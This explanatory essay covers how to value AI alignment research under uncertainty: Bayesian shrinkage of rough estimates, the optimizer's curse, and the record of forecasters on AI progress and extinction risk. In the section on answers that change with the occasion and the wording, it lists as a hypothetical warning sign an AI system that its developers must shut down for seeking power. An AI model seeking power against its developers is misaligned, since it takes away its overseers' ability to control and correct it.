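Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) argues that the estimate itself should be adjusted by an amount that depends on how rough it is, rather than only given a wide range. For example, a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants aren't that good.

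Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for the post. Let m be the value someone would expect before seeing any estimate, with standard deviation s. Let x be the estimate, with an error of standard deviation e. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the best guess is

adjusted value = (m / s² + x / e²) / (1 / s² + 1 / e²)

The rougher the estimate, the closer the adjusted value stays to m, so a larger claim can end up worth less than a smaller one. If m is 0, s is 1, and someone claims a value of X with an error as large as X itself, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Karnofsky meant this as an answer to people who say that saving humanity is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success justifies the donation.

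The same method works with logarithms. Suppose, as an invented prior, that a funder believes projects at this price typically remove 0.1 basis points of risk, give or take a factor of ten. An estimate of 1 basis point becomes about 0.29 basis points with the 12-fold error above, and 0.14 with the 243-fold error. An estimate of 100 basis points with a 12-fold error becomes about 2.5.

| Estimate | Error either way | Adjusted value | Reduction |
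|---|---|---|---|
| 1 basis point | 12 times | 0.29 | 71% |
| 1 basis point | 243 times | 0.14 | 86% |
| 100 basis points | 12 times | 2.5 | 97% |

Karnofsky objected to the common practice of multiplying a model's result by 10% or 20% to be cautious. The right reduction depends on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the two are, so the same discount will be too large for some projects and too small for others.

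The prior is hard to find. A commenter, David Barry, showed how much it matters using an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, save a life for $100. He assumed that this put them at the edge of the best 5% of charities. If costs per life saved span a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they span a factor of 10, it does so for about $260. Nobody has comparable data for alignment research, because no project has a measured effect on existential risk. Karnofsky himself thought a formal prior might be less accurate than his intuition, since he could only include what he could name and justify.

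The shape of the prior also matters. In the comments, Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a bell curve, or its lognormal version, fits such extreme cases. The formula gives very little weight to huge estimates because a bell curve makes huge true values almost impossible. A different prior might assume that one project in 1,000 is 1,000 times as good as the typical one. If an evaluation recognises all of these exceptional projects but also mistakes 1% of ordinary ones for them, a project it rates as exceptional has a 9% chance of being so. That project's expected value is about 92 times the typical project's.

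The main disagreement about alignment research seems to be whether a few projects might matter enormously. People who think so can accept Karnofsky's argument and still fund long shots, as long as they can evaluate projects better than chance.

### The optimizer's curse

A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate its value, even if each estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest selects for errors in a project's favour as well as for good projects. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse* and proposed Bayesian adjustments like Karnofsky's as a form of "disciplined skepticism".

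In the simplest case in Smith and Winkler's "The Optimizer's Curse", three options have the same true value and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 above the true value. This gap shrinks if the options' true values differ, but more slowly than they first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives new figures because the original simulation had an error.

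| Gap between the options' true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The second row originally gave a disappointment of 0.22, less than half the correct value.

For a funder of alignment research, the errors are much larger. Suppose ten projects each really remove 1 basis point, and each estimate has the independent 12-fold error. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 9 basis points, so a funder who picks that project will overestimate its benefit about ninefold, although nobody exaggerated. If all ten estimates use the same guesses for the baseline, adoption and effectiveness, only the other two inputs can make the estimates differ, and selection inflates the highest estimate about fourfold. Any error in the shared guesses remains, but it affects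 every project equally.

*The optimizer's curse* is therefore worst when an evaluator compares many options using independent and very rough estimates, as generally happens in an open call for alignment proposals. It also affects comparisons between causes. If global health estimates are accurate to within a factor of two and AI safety estimates to within a factor of 30, the top of a combined list will contain too many AI projects. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, opens with an imagined case of this kind, in which Karnofsky looks at an analysis of an intervention against existential risk from AI.

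### The case for writing numbers down

In the comments on the GiveWell post, Amodei took Karnofsky to mean that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that explicit calculations are usually too difficult to be a good way of reaching it. Karnofsky granted that outsiders can check a formula for fairness and consistency, which they can't do with an intuition, but he thought that very rough formulas lose more in accuracy than they gain in transparency.

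Readers can find mistakes in the published models because the assumptions are written down. A member of Samotsvety could correct the career calculator because its author had stated a baseline of 0.75% and named the group as the source. Anyone who reads Jones's equations can see that they compare ten years of benefit with one year of cost. An unexplained judgement that AI safety is a good cause might contain the same mistakes, but readers would have no way to find them.

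Comparing numerical estimates also reveals where people disagree. Carlsmith and the superforecasters, for example, estimated each premise of his argument separately, and they differed mostly over whether humanity would recover from a disaster. This helps a researcher choose what to study next, even if both overall risk estimates are wrong.

Karger made a similar argument about policy, that governments and officials who discuss the danger from AI already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. He compared the tournament to the surveys that have tracked economists' inflation expectations since the 1960s, which let people see how opinion changes. A published forecast also gives critics something definite to disagree with. This argument is a reason to collect forecasts, but it doesn't justify spending money as if they were right.

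Karnofsky advises relying most on conclusions that several unrelated analyses support. That is hard to do here because many models of alignment research borrow the same baselines and returns curves, and the two main studies of conditional forecasts questioned many of the same people, so ten such estimates that agree may contain little more information than one or two.

### What forecasters got right and wrong

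Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time for it to be useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback in the field is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The tournament included short-range questions partly to find out whether people who forecast these well have different views about the long run from other people.

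By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the participants' forecasts. Both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
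| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so together they probably favour the experts' view of AI progress only slightly more strongly than one of them would alone. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would be valid only if the questions were independent.

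This is some reason to trust the experts more on timing, but not necessarily on the baseline. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, though the median of all forecasts was much more accurate. Most important for these models, the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

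Other evidence is mixed. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But a commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that some of the strongest performers in a separate 2023 forecasting contest, including Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter acknowledged that these were a few cases that had happened to attract attention.

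The biorisk forecasters also underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. A risk model needs both forecasts, and the errors shift its estimate in opposite directions.

More tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will be more useful for checking the timing input than the baseline. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon it would become dangerous.

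### Answers that change with the occasion and the wording

A forecast is a poor input if the same person gives a different one a few months later. Seven superforecasters answered both conditional trees surveys, which were less than a year apart. Five kept their estimates and two raised theirs about fourfold, which is more than the threefold uncertainty in the lognormal example. Seven people are too few to measure how stable these forecasts are.

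The same seven also estimated the risk under combinations of four warning signs, such as an AI system that its developers have to shut down for seeking power. If all four happen, their average estimate rises to 10.7 times its current level, or about 10%. If none happens, it falls to about 0.3 times. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check, as questions settle from 2030, whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. If they don't, it would be hard to justify using their conditional forecasts to value research.

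The tournament's AI experts privately put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% in their first answers, and at 3% after four months of discussion. The superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger said this could reflect either persuasion or the growing attention to AI safety at the time. Halving the experts' baseline halves the estimated value of every project that depends on it.

Changing the wording had the largest effect. Several hundred members of the public gave a median chance of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. The institute then showed the same people a list of events with known probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. A project that cuts the risk from AI by a relative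 1% would remove 2 basis points of risk under the first AI estimate and about 0.000003 basis points under the second.

The low answers aren't obviously better. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained, and they may have meant only that the risk is very small. The percentage scale has a similar problem, because people seldom use percentages for one-in-a-million events. Karger mentioned an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

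At the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on them, but a commenter pointed out that the drop in the experiment was six orders of magnitude, so a much smaller one could still matter. If superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of 1,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000, and no alignment project could reduce the risk by more than 0.04 basis points.

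Researchers can test how best to word these questions without waiting for 2100. Statistics show how many people die each year from lightning, bee stings or falling objects, so researchers can find out which wording produces the most accurate answers about rare events. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people suggested that some wordings work better than others. He advised anyone who uses these forecasts in a model to add extra uncertainty until someone applies the best wordings to extinction.
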